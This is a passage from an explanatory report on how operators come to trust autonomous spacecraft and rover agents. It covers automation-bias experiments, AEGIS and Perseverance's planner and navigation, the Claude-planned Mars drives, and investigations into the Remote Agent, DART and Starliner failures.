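Many operators want an agent to explain itself. The US Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment on whether explanations preserve people's confidence in an agent when it makes mistakes. Participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers and a small robot move through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening. The robot always gave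 the reason for its action and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also explained the logic behind its decision.

The extra information did not prevent a loss of confidence. Participants who had seen an error continued to rate the robot as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes. Their ratings improved slowly, but participants remained less sure of their own judgement of the robot until the end of the trials. More transparency increased trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

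In other Army experiments, however, people were better at accepting an agent's correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones when the agent was more transparent, according to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems. The two findings are compatible because people in those experiments could use the explanation to decide whether to accept a plan, while those who watched the squad could only evaluate a robot that had already acted. An explanation may be most useful before an agent acts, when an operator can still use it to catch a mistake.

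*"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) describes two experiments, each with more than 500 people, on software that makes recommendations. Explanations and control settings, which designers often add to increase trust, could make people trust the software too much. Lower reliability reduced this effect because it encouraged people to use their own judgement.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

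The more reliable an agent is, the less its operators tend to check it. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments on aids that raise alarms. As the aids became more accurate, people more often accepted their output blindly and less often looked for other evidence. This was true when an alarm sounded and when the aid stayed silent. Checking seemed to decline more steeply when the aid was silent, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

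Checking a reliable agent less often is mostly sensible, since checking takes time and is rarely needed, but it can do harm when the agent is wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) links over-reliance to a long period of good performance before the first failure. The AutoCAMS results support this only in part, because no more students were misled after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Five correct diagnoses may be enough to make some people careless, or 20 may be too few to show the effect of thousands.

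In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from face-recognition software. Those who said they trusted the software gained more accuracy from it, but they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. On average, both they and the sceptics were less accurate than the software alone.

This is awkward for the surveyed astronauts who wanted both high reliability and a human override. If the AI were 99% reliable, the person with the override would see few errors and might miss a serious one. A more reliable agent can still leave fewer uncaught errors overall, even though the person is more likely to miss each error it makes.

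Rodriguez suggests that somewhat lower reliability can help people calibrate their trust, because they see enough mistakes to recognise them. That might suit software that recommends films, but on a spacecraft every additional error could do damage. It would be safer to stage the errors in a simulator, much as Manzey and colleagues did when they made their aid fail at the start of a session.

### From students to trained crews

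The AutoCAMS students were new to the simulation when they began training, and no lives depended on their choice of repair. Astronauts train for years and would have a strong reason to check an agent's advice, but training alone may not be enough. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. When the aid's advice was wrong, the pilots performed worse than they did with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. In another simulator study that Manzey and colleagues cite, pilots looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and still mistook the mode.

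The pace of the experiments is also unrealistic. The first group of AutoCAMS students dealt with 19 faults in two hours of work with the aid. At the space station's average of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, a crew would take about 11 years to see that many. On a three-year trip to Mars, they might see five. They would have few chances to learn when the agent was likely to be wrong, and they could forget how to manage without it between anomalies. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their short sessions may underestimate this loss of skill.

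Crews will often be tired as well. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey point out in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* that researchers know little about how an operator's condition changes the effects of an aid. A tired astronaut might accept a wrong diagnosis more readily than a rested student, or might be more careful because they know they are tired. Unlike the AutoCAMS students, a crew member also has a colleague who can look at the same readings, although two people who both expect the agent to be right may overlook the same contradiction.

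Experiments with newer kinds of agent have only begun to address these questions. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers rarely study how trust forms when a robot is fully autonomous. In many experiments, a hidden person controls the robot, or the robot follows a script to recover from mistakes. In their pilot study, a robot worked with people without hidden control or scripted recovery, but the study compared styles of interaction rather than levels of reliability.

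In *Human Factors Experiment Design Process*, Ulusoy, Reisman and Kaufman (2024) designed experiments in which people take apart, inspect and assemble equipment for a deep-space habitat while a language model assistant answers their questions. They plan to measure performance, workload, trust and people's willingness to help the assistant. An experiment of this kind could also vary how often the assistant is wrong. Its errors might be harder to catch than those in AutoCAMS, which had only nine possible faults and let a student check most diagnoses with two to four readings. A language model can give a fluent answer to almost any question, and the crew may have no instrument that would show the answer is wrong.

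## What agents have achieved in flight, and how operators came to accept them

Two rovers on Mars have relied on agents for years, so their operators' decisions are a useful check on the surveys and experiments. These operators risked losing real spacecraft and had to decide how much error to tolerate. For some tasks, they accepted success rates well below the 99% that most of the surveyed astronauts required in the most demanding scenario.

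### Choosing rocks for a laser

The Curiosity rover's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and determines the rock's composition from the flash of plasma. After a drive, scientists on Earth can't choose a target near the rover until pictures arrive. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is software that lets the rover choose for itself. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes how AEGIS analyses an image from the rover's cameras, identifies geological features, ranks them and immediately points ChemCam at its choice. AEGIS can also refine ChemCam's aim (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover’s ChemCam Instrument*).

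The team activated AEGIS in stages. At first it planned activities without performing them, so its early mistakes could not waste a laser shot.

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 kilometres of driving into new terrain, AEGIS picked the most desired target material more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% or so without intelligent targeting. The 93% measures how often AEGIS's choice matched the scientists' first preference, not safety or whether the observation worked. Every observation produced a successful geochemical measurement, so when AEGIS missed the preferred material, the scientists still got data about a less interesting rock.

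The 24% success rate of blind shots explains more about why scientists accepted AEGIS than the software's own success rate does. AEGIS chooses targets when nobody on Earth can, so the alternative is a nearly blind shot or no shot at all. In 100 uses, it would find the preferred material about 69 more times than blind shots would. Even an agent that was right only 60% of the time would have been a large improvement.

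The sample was small. According to JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*, AEGIS directed ChemCam 54 times in roughly its first year, and the team used it on almost every drive when there was enough power. If those were 54 independent choices and three were wrong, the true success rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. That uncertainty would be alarming in a docking system, but 86% is still far better than 24% for choosing rocks.

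AEGIS is also on Perseverance, where it selects targets for the SuperCam instrument during or immediately after long drives, according to *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*.

### Drives that stop themselves

Choosing a bad path can do a rover much more harm than choosing the wrong rock to study. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. Curiosity's software therefore checks the rover's state eight times a second during a drive and stops the drive if a reading goes outside set limits, which is a form of runtime assurance.

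In its first seven years, Curiosity attempted 738 drives and completed 622 (84%). Its fault protection prevented or cut short the other 116, 63 because of checks on the rover's mobility and 53 because of faults unrelated to driving. Many of the interrupted drives had already covered some ground, so the rover still achieved 91.7% of the distance it attempted. The completion rate is less worrying than it may sound, because a stop typically delays the team but leaves the rover intact.

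Perseverance drives much further by itself. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that by December 2025 it had attempted more than 42 kilometres of driving, over 90% of it autonomously. But their breakdown attributes only 75% of the distance to the standard autonomous mode, in which the rover steers around hazards, and 23% to a mode in which it simply follows a path sent from Earth.

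The rover measures how far it has moved by visual odometry, which compares successive camera images, because spinning wheels could otherwise look like forward motion. Visual odometry has succeeded 99.83% of the time, but 34 of its failures, 42% of the mission's total, happened on one 75-metre stretch of ground with almost no visible features. Those figures imply about 81 failures in some 48,000 attempts. If the attempts were evenly spaced, about 85 took place on that stretch and roughly 40% of them failed, whereas an operator who knew only the average would have expected one failure in 600.

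The failures stopped two drives. For the third, the rover's planners switched off the standard protection against odometry failures and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They knew the ground was firm and that the rover's design would let it free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. Failures continued for 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible features. The operators had accepted a much less reliable sensor because they could limit the harm it might do.

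Limits can also be too strict. When Perseverance landed, its navigation software was limited to slopes of 16 degrees or less, a figure based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand dunes. That was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024, steeper, rockier ground prevented any autonomous navigation. Engineers used randomized simulations to show that they could raise the limit without harming overall performance, and in August 2025 the team began using a software update with 14 changes to driving and position-finding. The test rover on Earth was missing motors, so the team kept some of the new features disabled until it could test them.

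Maimone and colleagues also describe an agent that runs on faulty hardware. Perseverance can work out its position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. It does this on a fast commercial processor that lacks protection against radiation, and at least 46 cells in the processor's memory no longer hold data reliably. The software avoids the known bad cells, repeats the calculation, and accepts an answer only when two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. In February 2026 the first attempt failed and the next two matched. Repetition works here because memory errors are largely random, unlike a mistake in the map, which would affect every run.

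### A planner that runs the rover's day

Before October 2023, operators fixed the time of each of Perseverance's activities in advance. They could not predict exactly how long an activity would last or how much heating a cold motor would need, so they overestimated both and added a margin. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, explains that this left the rover, which drains its battery just by being awake, with unused time and energy.

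Since 5 October 2023, the onboard planner has decided when to wake the rover, warm its mechanisms and start each activity. Operators still choose the activities and constrain when each may happen. If an activity fails or finishes early, the planner draws up a new schedule. It does this about 16 times a day on average, with a range of 5 to 55 (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*).

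The rover's main computer has about one-fiftieth of the computing power of a modern phone. To keep the calculation short, the planner places activities one after another and doesn't go back to try another arrangement. It can therefore miss a better schedule, but this simple method let its developers prove that every calculation finishes. That guarantee matters more to operators than fitting slightly more activity into the rover's day.

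The developers expected the planner to cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some science campaigns in 25% fewer days. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised science productivity by more than 10%. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reported that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly. The developers' expectations were for energy use and campaign length, so the productivity gain doesn't show whether the planner met them.

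Chien's earlier figures suggest that some of the gain comes from activities that operators mark as optional, to run only if time and energy are left over. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of optional activities ran successfully, which added about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. As in the mock Neptune mission, the 96% doesn't measure the agent's accuracy, because skipping an observation can be the right decision.

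### Failures, and the hours people work

By late September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days and executed 11,864 activities. No anomaly had forced the team to return to its old way of working. By the rule of three, this record implies, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.8% of plans would force such a return. The rule assumes that every plan carries the same risk, which is doubtful because the team kept giving the planner new abilities during those two years.

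The Mars 2020 team stayed with Simple Planner partly because going back would have been inconvenient, and it might have gone back if that had been easy. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, Waldram (2025) explains that the team wanted to avoid maintaining two systems, because staff would need training in both and switching between them could cause commanding errors.

Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission over the same period. The count is broad because it includes anything new in how the team worked. Six reports concerned failed activities. The planner's code caused one of these failures by rejecting a plan that had arrived by an unusual route, and partly caused another, in which an activity was never scheduled. Most of the rest involved heating. People had to review the automatically generated heating instructions by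 hand, and that review was prone to error.

Six reports over the 7,810 activities completed by January 2025 is about one per 1,300 activities. This figure roughly measures how often problems were reported, but it is not an error rate, because a poor decision that did no harm might never have been reported.

The evidence that the planner reduced workload is weaker than the evidence that it made the rover more productive. One goal was to let the team finish each round of planning in five hours, but as of early 2025 it was averaging 6.5. Waldram gives no earlier average, so it is unclear whether planning had become faster or slower. Operators also had a new problem, because the planner saved energy that the conservative models on the ground had not predicted, and it was hard to use that energy before the battery filled up.

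### How the team came to rely on the planner

The team did not try to measure the planner's reliability statistically. Engineers ran 182 test cases, most aimed at particular functions such as heating or waking up, and opened 59 problem reports. They dropped formal randomised testing because they already had hundreds of real plans from the rover's first 500 or so days of surface operations. If all 182 cases had been clean, independent and typical of flight, they would have supported a reliability of only 98.4% at 95% confidence. The cases met none of those conditions, but they were valuable because they exposed 59 problems, compared with the six anomalies Reich and Chien count in flight.

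After the tests, the team increased the planner's authority gradually.

| When | What the planner controlled on Mars |
|---|---|
| First trial, 2023 | About half an hour of dummy activities that moved nothing |
| Second trial, 2023 | Dummy activities, plus heating, sleeping, waking and communication periods |
| Third trial, 2023 | A full Martian day of real science and engineering |
| From October 2023 | Routine operations, with flexible timing but a fixed order of activities |
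| Later | Activities in a flexible order, longer drives and optional activities |

The three trials took place between May and July. In August, staff rehearsed the whole process on a full-scale test rover, with realistic shifts and procedures. More than 150 people attended training, which lasted over ten hours. For about the first six months of operations, an expert on the planner sat with the teams that prepared commands and analysed results.

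Scientists also needed reassurance, so Waldram told them that the planner would adjust the times of their activities but that they would still control the content. Similarly, the telescope operators told Fitzgerald and colleagues that they were willing to let software make schedules but not set priorities. Waldram's team removed flexible timing where it could cause damage. For example, switching the heater of the sample-handling arm on and off puts extra load on the arm, so operators force the rover to stay awake through certain steps.

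Waldram says that operators came to trust the system once they got used to its constraints and saw the savings in time and energy. Lifting the restrictions of the first phase then became the team's highest strategic priority. One scientist was delighted when filming of dust devils took place two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them. These accounts come from people who built and introduced the system, and nobody published a measurement of trust before and after, but asking for more autonomy is a fairly convincing sign of acceptance.

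Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who predicted that pilots would probably switch off an automated system after a single mistake, but Perseverance's operators kept their planner through 25 anomaly reports. The operators had hours to investigate each problem, whereas a pilot has to decide during the flight whether to believe the next warning.

### Routes planned by a generative model

In December 2025, JPL engineers used an agent with a much shorter record, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model Claude, to plan two of Perseverance's drives. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model examined orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

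Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that people reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images the model had used, so the rover's drivers divided the route into shorter segments. That change is hard to reconcile with JPL's announcement, which describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners".

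The model had very little authority. It proposed a route, people could change or reject it, and the rover's own navigation still steered around obstacles between waypoints. The US military's scheme for grading software has a similar category, for systems whose commands someone else must complete. The drives therefore tested the model, simulator, drivers and rover together. Even for that combination, two successes show only that reliability is at least 22%, at 95% confidence. The engineers estimated that the model would halve route-planning time, which would be a substantial benefit even if people still had to check every route.

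### Satellites that dodge too often

Near Earth, operators accept a system whose actions are almost all unnecessary. Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the half-year to May 2026, and SpaceX's threshold for manoeuvring is a collision risk of 3 in 10 million. If the risk had been exactly that each time, the manoeuvres would together have prevented an average of 0.06 collisions, or about one every eight years at that rate. At the industry's usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, the same number of manoeuvres would have prevented about 21 collisions, and 9,999 in every 10,000 manoeuvres would still have been unnecessary.

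Very few of the software's manoeuvres avert a collision that would really have happened, but that is a poor measure of its performance, because an unnecessary manoeuvre uses only a little propellant, while failing to avoid a collision could destroy a satellite and scatter debris. The number of manoeuvres can't show how often the system misses a dangerous encounter, which is the failure rate an operator would most want to know.

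### Did low stakes make moderate accuracy acceptable?

AEGIS fits this explanation well. Its errors did little harm, and scientists used it routinely at about 93% accuracy. The astronauts in Anderson's study likewise said they would tolerate more risk in a scientific experiment than in life support.

The onboard planner fits this pattern less well because it manages heat, sleep and power on a rover worth billions of dollars, so its errors could be very expensive. The operators accepted the risk that remained after they had restricted the planner's choices and kept the rover's fault protection in place. The team applied the same reasoning on a smaller scale to the drive across featureless ground. They asked what would happen if visual odometry failed for 20 metres, and relaxed the rule after finding the consequences tolerable.

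Operators may instead have accepted these agents because they are useful. AEGIS and the navigation software do work that nobody on Earth could do at the moment it is needed. Perseverance's planner saves energy, and as the rover's power source weakens, operators have more reason to tolerate the planner's faults. Waldram offers some evidence that usefulness matters apart from reliability. The team left several of the planner's functions switched off, including one that optimises the volume of data, because their benefit to operations didn't justify the cost of developing and testing them.

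These cases can't show how much usefulness and tight limits each contributed to acceptance, because the agents that operators adopted had both. A very useful agent whose errors nobody could contain would be a better test, but mission managers have had good reasons not to fly one.

### The agents that stayed on the ground

Freed, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that managers in the early 2000s rarely flew intelligent control software, because they usually considered it an unacceptable risk. When they did fly it, they restricted its use. Remote Agent's developers had intended it to control a spacecraft for a whole mission, but managers gave it only partial control for two weeks. They allowed the agent on the Earth Observing-1 satellite to run only after the satellite had finished its main mission.

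Because of this selection, the agents in the flight record are more reliable than agents in general. Suppose managers review 20 agents, ten that err on one demand in 1,000 and ten that err on one in 20. They approve all the good agents and reject nine of the ten poor ones. The 11 that fly have an average error rate of about 0.5%, while the average for all 20 is about 2.6%. Anyone who used the flight record to predict the error rate of a new, unreviewed agent would underestimate it by a factor of nearly five.

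Selection also affects an agent's record within a single mission. Perseverance's navigation software built its early record on slopes of less than 16 degrees because its operators would not let it climb anything steeper. That record was good evidence that the software could handle similar ground, but it could not show how the software would perform on the crater rim.

Freed and colleagues suggest that a long history of use may be the most effective source of trust in complex software. But managers won't fly an agent without a history, and an agent can't acquire one on the ground. Earth Observing-1 was a chance to build that history because its main mission was complete and a failure would have mattered much less. The satellite then used an onboard planner operationally for more than 12 years.

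## What failures in flight reveal about expectations

A good flight record gives operators little idea of how an agent will fail. Three spacecraft whose software surprised their own teams are more informative: Deep Space 1 in 1999, NASA's DART rendezvous craft in 2005 and Boeing's uncrewed Starliner capsule in 2019. Only Deep Space 1 carried an agent that reasoned about what to do. DART steered itself but mostly followed a programmed sequence, and Starliner used ordinary automation.

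### Remote Agent's deadlock

Remote Agent was the experimental software that managers allowed to control Deep Space 1 for a short trial. Operators gave it goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, instead of a timed list of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the software's three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke the tasks into commands and issued them. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify faults and suggest repairs. Together they controlled the ion engine, camera, navigation, attitude and some power switches.

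The project had set aside three weeks for testing the agent, but an earlier fault on the spacecraft and preparations for an asteroid encounter cut this to one week. Freed and colleagues report two. Managers therefore skipped a 12-hour warm-up and went straight to a two-day test with onboard planning. Bernard and colleagues, who built the agent, take this as strong evidence that the project already had confidence in it, though the shortage of time must also have influenced the decision.

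The test began on 17 May 1999. The next morning, controllers noticed that the agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. They sent the agent low-level commands to find out more, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met.

The developers found the cause that afternoon. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. A programmer had left out a "critical section", which stops one thread from interfering with another at a sensitive point. If two threads reached that point in the wrong order, each would wait forever for the other. This deadlock had never occurred on the ground, although the threads had reached that point thousands of times.

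Thousands of successes are weaker evidence than they sound. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent successes with the same timing as in flight would show, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of a deadlock was below one in 1,000 each time the threads met. If the chance was one in 1,000 and the threads met 100 times during a mission, the mission would have about a 10% chance of a deadlock.

The ground tests also differed from flight in ways that matter for a timing fault. The team ran more than 300 tests on simplified simulators and repeated them for six releases of the software, but ran only ten on one of the two most realistic testbeds and two on the other. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that only ten tests could be run on a realistic testbed in four weeks, because other teams needed it and it could not run faster than real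 time. Most tests also targeted the agent's models of the spacecraft. The bug was in the general-purpose reasoning software, which the developers assumed these tests would exercise as well.

Nobody had an estimate for the failure that stopped the agent. Before the experiment, the developers had measured a different weakness. If the planner had to make a new plan at certain moments, it would not finish in time. Those moments made up about 0.5% of the two-day test, or 14 minutes, and the team had a procedure ready for them.

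However, another group at NASA had already found the same mistake elsewhere in the code. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe using a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events in a simplified model of the software. They found five errors that the developers acknowledged testing would have missed. Pecheur reports that building the model took six weeks and checking it took less than a week. According to *Model Checking Programs*, one of the five errors later reappeared in a related module and caused the deadlock in flight. The group had checked an early version of the software, so they could not have caught a mistake that a programmer made afterwards.

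The team quickly wrote a patch, but the project refused to send it to the spacecraft without more testing. Instead, the developers worked overnight to design a six-hour test that covered the remaining objectives, and the agent ran it in flight on 21 May with the bug still in place. They considered another deadlock very unlikely because of their experience on the ground, which is an odd argument, since that experience hadn't led them to expect the first one. Their better argument was that a contingency procedure would let them meet most of the objectives even if the agent deadlocked again.

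During the second run, the agent handled three simulated failures. A missing message about the ion engine also left the agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error did no harm, and the experiment met 100% of its objectives. That figure counts abilities that the agent demonstrated at least once and isn't a success rate, so the agent could score 100% even though it deadlocked in one of its two runs and made this error in the other.

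The deadlock did little damage because people could easily take back control. A single command from the ground, or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could shut the agent down. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could recover the spacecraft from the agent.

### How DART ran into its target

DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, was unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name. It launched on 15 April 2005 to approach an old military satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it for most of a day without help from the ground. Less than 11 hours into the flight, DART hit the satellite. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces how this happened:

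1. DART's software continually estimated the craft's position and velocity and compared them with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded its estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver.
2. The receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each new estimate started with an error and drifted until it triggered another reset. This happened about every three minutes, or some 220 times in 11 hours.
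3. A setting called the gain determined how much weight the software gave to measurements rather than to its own estimates. Engineers had lowered the gain late in development, so the measurements could no longer pull the estimates back. The original setting would have broken the cycle.
4. The thrusters kept firing to correct the craft's course on the basis of these wrong estimates, and used far too much gas.
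5. DART was supposed to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. This would have made its close-range sensor start measuring distance as well as direction. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, and the switch never happened.
6. The sensor's directions became more accurate as DART got closer, so the craft pointed itself straight at the satellite without knowing how far away it was.
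7. The collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

Almost four minutes later, DART began its planned departure because its software had calculated that the gas was nearly gone. About 30% was left, enough to extend the mission by only a few minutes. The satellite survived and returned to service.

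The GPS receiver's accuracy was within the written requirement, so the receiver would have passed a test against its specification. The design was supposed to tolerate velocity errors of up to two metres per second, but it failed with an error less than a third that size.

The wrong assumptions were about how the parts worked together. Most of the team believed that the navigation software ignored the receiver's velocity reading, so nobody corrected the reading's known error, and the simulator used a perfect reading. Engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working entirely, but not if it kept working with small errors. Pressure to launch on schedule then kept them from testing the new gain with the flight hardware and software. The investigators concluded that an adequate test would have exposed the problem.

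The collision avoidance system resembled runtime assurance, but it relied on the same navigation data whose errors it was meant to guard against. Suppose navigation goes badly wrong on one approach in 100 and a safeguard fails on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one approach in 10,000. But if bad navigation data always disables the safeguard, both happen on one in 100, and the safeguard gives no protection against navigation failures. The investigators recommended that future rendezvous craft carry a collision avoidance sensor that is completely separate from the main navigation sensors.

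Ground staff noticed irregularities in DART's navigation early in the mission, and later saw that it was using too much fuel, but they couldn't intervene because the craft had no way to receive commands. Its designers considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. That seems a poor reason to leave out a command link, since a craft can show that it doesn't need help while still being able to receive it. Remote Agent's developers demonstrated on-board planning even though it had an off switch. A command link might not have saved DART's mission, but it would have let controllers try to move the craft away.

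NASA's own expectations also changed after it selected DART as a cheap, high-risk experiment with a proposed cost of $47 million. By launch, the mission had cost $110 million and become the first flight demonstration for the agency's plans to return to the Moon and go on to Mars. NASA was now much less willing to see it fail, but the design still could not tolerate a single fault. DART fully or partly met 11 of its 27 objectives, but none of the 14 for operations near the satellite, which were the point of the mission.

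### Starliner's wrong clock

The Starliner capsule launched towards the space station on 20 December 2019 with nobody on board. After separating from the rocket, it was to carry out a set of manoeuvres at times fixed by a mission clock, without its software weighing goals or choosing between plans. This is automation by NASA's definition.

The capsule set its clock by reading the time from its Atlas V rocket. According to NASA, a coding error made it read the time before the terminal count, the stage of the countdown at which the rocket sets the correct launch time. The clock was therefore wrong by about 11 hours.

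The rocket released the capsule on a path that would not reach orbit unless the capsule fired its engines about 31 minutes after lift-off. The capsule's clock was wrong, so the engines did not fire on time. NASASpaceflight (2019) reports that the smaller thrusters fired repeatedly to hold the capsule in position for a burn that was not taking place. Controllers saw the problem and sent commands, but had trouble getting through. By the time they got the capsule into a stable orbit, it had used 25% more propellant than planned and could not go to the station. It landed safely two days later.

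The mistake was to assume that the time on the rocket was already valid when the capsule read it. The thrusters carried out their commands correctly, so better thrusters would not have helped. An engineer who counted only how often the capsule executed its commands could have given it a nearly perfect score.

Boeing had a chance to find the error before the flight, when it took the capsule's avionics to the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, and simulated the launch with both sets of equipment. But it ended the simulation when the capsule separated. Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week* quotes John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, as saying that the test would have revealed the missed burn if it had continued that far. The team had preferred to test the mission in "chunks", which can miss errors like this one that occur in one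 chunk and show their effects in the next.

In The Space Review's *The year of commercial crew comes to an end, without crew*, Boeing's Jim Chilton says of the result, "We are surprised," and points to a very large body of integrated tests that NASA had approved.

After the missed burn, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second error. It could have made the service module fire the wrong thrusters and hit the capsule when the two separated before re-entry. They corrected it in time. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020) states that ground intervention prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases. Astronauts training for the next flight told SpaceNews that a crew could have given controllers more options, since Starliner can be flown by hand. They may be right, but a crew would first have had to realise that the clock was wrong.

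The review of Starliner's Orbital Flight Test ended with 80 recommendations. Of these, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including one for an end-to-end test before every flight, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). SpaceNews reported that Boeing and NASA had closed all 80 by June 2021.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

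An operator can't calculate a failure probability from these investigations, because they don't count the comparable flights that went right. Three failures would be a rate of 10% across 30 similar missions, but 1% across 300. Even the number of failures is unclear, since DART could count as one failed mission or as 220 faulty resets.

Investigators also know the outcome. *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006) reports Scott Croomes's view that removing any one of several causes would have prevented the accident. That makes each cause look obvious to fix, but before launch it was one detail among many. Remote Agent's developers and testers filed 580 problem reports in two years, and nobody could have known which remaining flaw would matter in flight. After the deadlock, NASA researchers spent a weekend testing whether their tools could have found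 it, but they knew there was a bug to find. The model check two years earlier is better evidence for the method, because the researchers did it without that knowledge.

In the last months before the Remote Agent experiment, a board of senior staff reviewed 66 proposed software changes and rejected 18, because a late fix could introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. In hindsight, someone who knew only about the deadlock might blame the board's caution for leaving bugs in place. But on DART, a late change that lowered a gain went ahead without proper testing and contributed to the mission's failure.

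Early explanations can also be wrong. Boeing first attributed Starliner's communication trouble to a gap between relay satellites, then to the direction the capsule was facing. The review team later traced it to radio interference.

### Sharing what went wrong

Other operators can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. NASA at first published only a ten-page summary of the DART report because of export controls, although NASA Watch later found a much longer version online. Some inquiries also stop too soon. Starliner had thruster trouble on both of its uncrewed flights and again in 2024 with two astronauts on board. In Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, says that earlier investigations stopped before finding the direct cause or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly".

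*Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* (Jones, Stafford and colleagues, 2021) proposes that future missions be required to store data on anomalies, and that a group of existing missions begin sharing operations data in a pilot programme. The proposal comes from a partnership of NASA, the Department of the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Fifteen experts from the agencies assessed 11 obstacles to trusted autonomy. The lack of published anomaly data was the only one that most of them thought needed little new technology to fix. The difficulty is mainly organisational, since manufacturers may not want to show one another their failures.

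Jones and colleagues want the data chiefly so that engineers can build software that detects and diagnoses faults faster. The data could also help operators calibrate their trust. DART worked as planned through launch and rendezvous, then failed close to its target. An operator who knew this would have reason to watch a similar craft closely as it changed sensors near a satellite, but not to distrust it for the whole flight.

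An archive of anomalies alone would, like the investigation reports, leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. The proposed pilot would also cover routine telemetry. If missions recorded every decision their software made, analysts could work out how often it failed and under what conditions.

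## From expectations to design and certification

Even with a complete record of an agent's failures, someone would have to decide how many are too many. For most official requirements, engineers and agency leaders make that decision, starting from the consequences of failure. Operators also have a claim to decide, because they bear many of those consequences, know the work, and can leave an agent switched off.

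### Should operators set the requirement?

When an agent fails, an astronaut may die, or a flight controller may lose a mission they are responsible for. Insurers, regulators and the wider community also have something to lose, according to a study by MITRE, a US research organisation, cited by Hobbs and colleagues. People who live under a rocket's flight path have more at stake in its destruct computer than the launch team does. On a science mission, researchers who never command the spacecraft need its agent to select data without bias.

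Having a lot at stake also doesn't help anyone estimate a probability. An astronaut with good reason to fear a life-support failure may still ask for too little reliability, or for far more than the task needs. The 99% reliability that most of the surveyed astronauts wanted could be too low or too high, depending on how often the agent acts and what happens when it is wrong.

Operators' knowledge of the work is a better reason to listen to them. The telescope operators knew which missed observations could wait. But operators' views on reliability change with experience. One of Anderson's respondents wrote that trust in AI should be calibrated over time and that the answers could look different later. Hobbs and colleagues report that experts in a task may trust its automation less than other people do, and that limited research links trust to age, culture and personality. Operators should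 change their minds as evidence arrives, but a requirement has to stay fixed for the years it takes to build a spacecraft. If the requirement were based on the first crew's opinions, a later crew could find the finished agent unacceptable.

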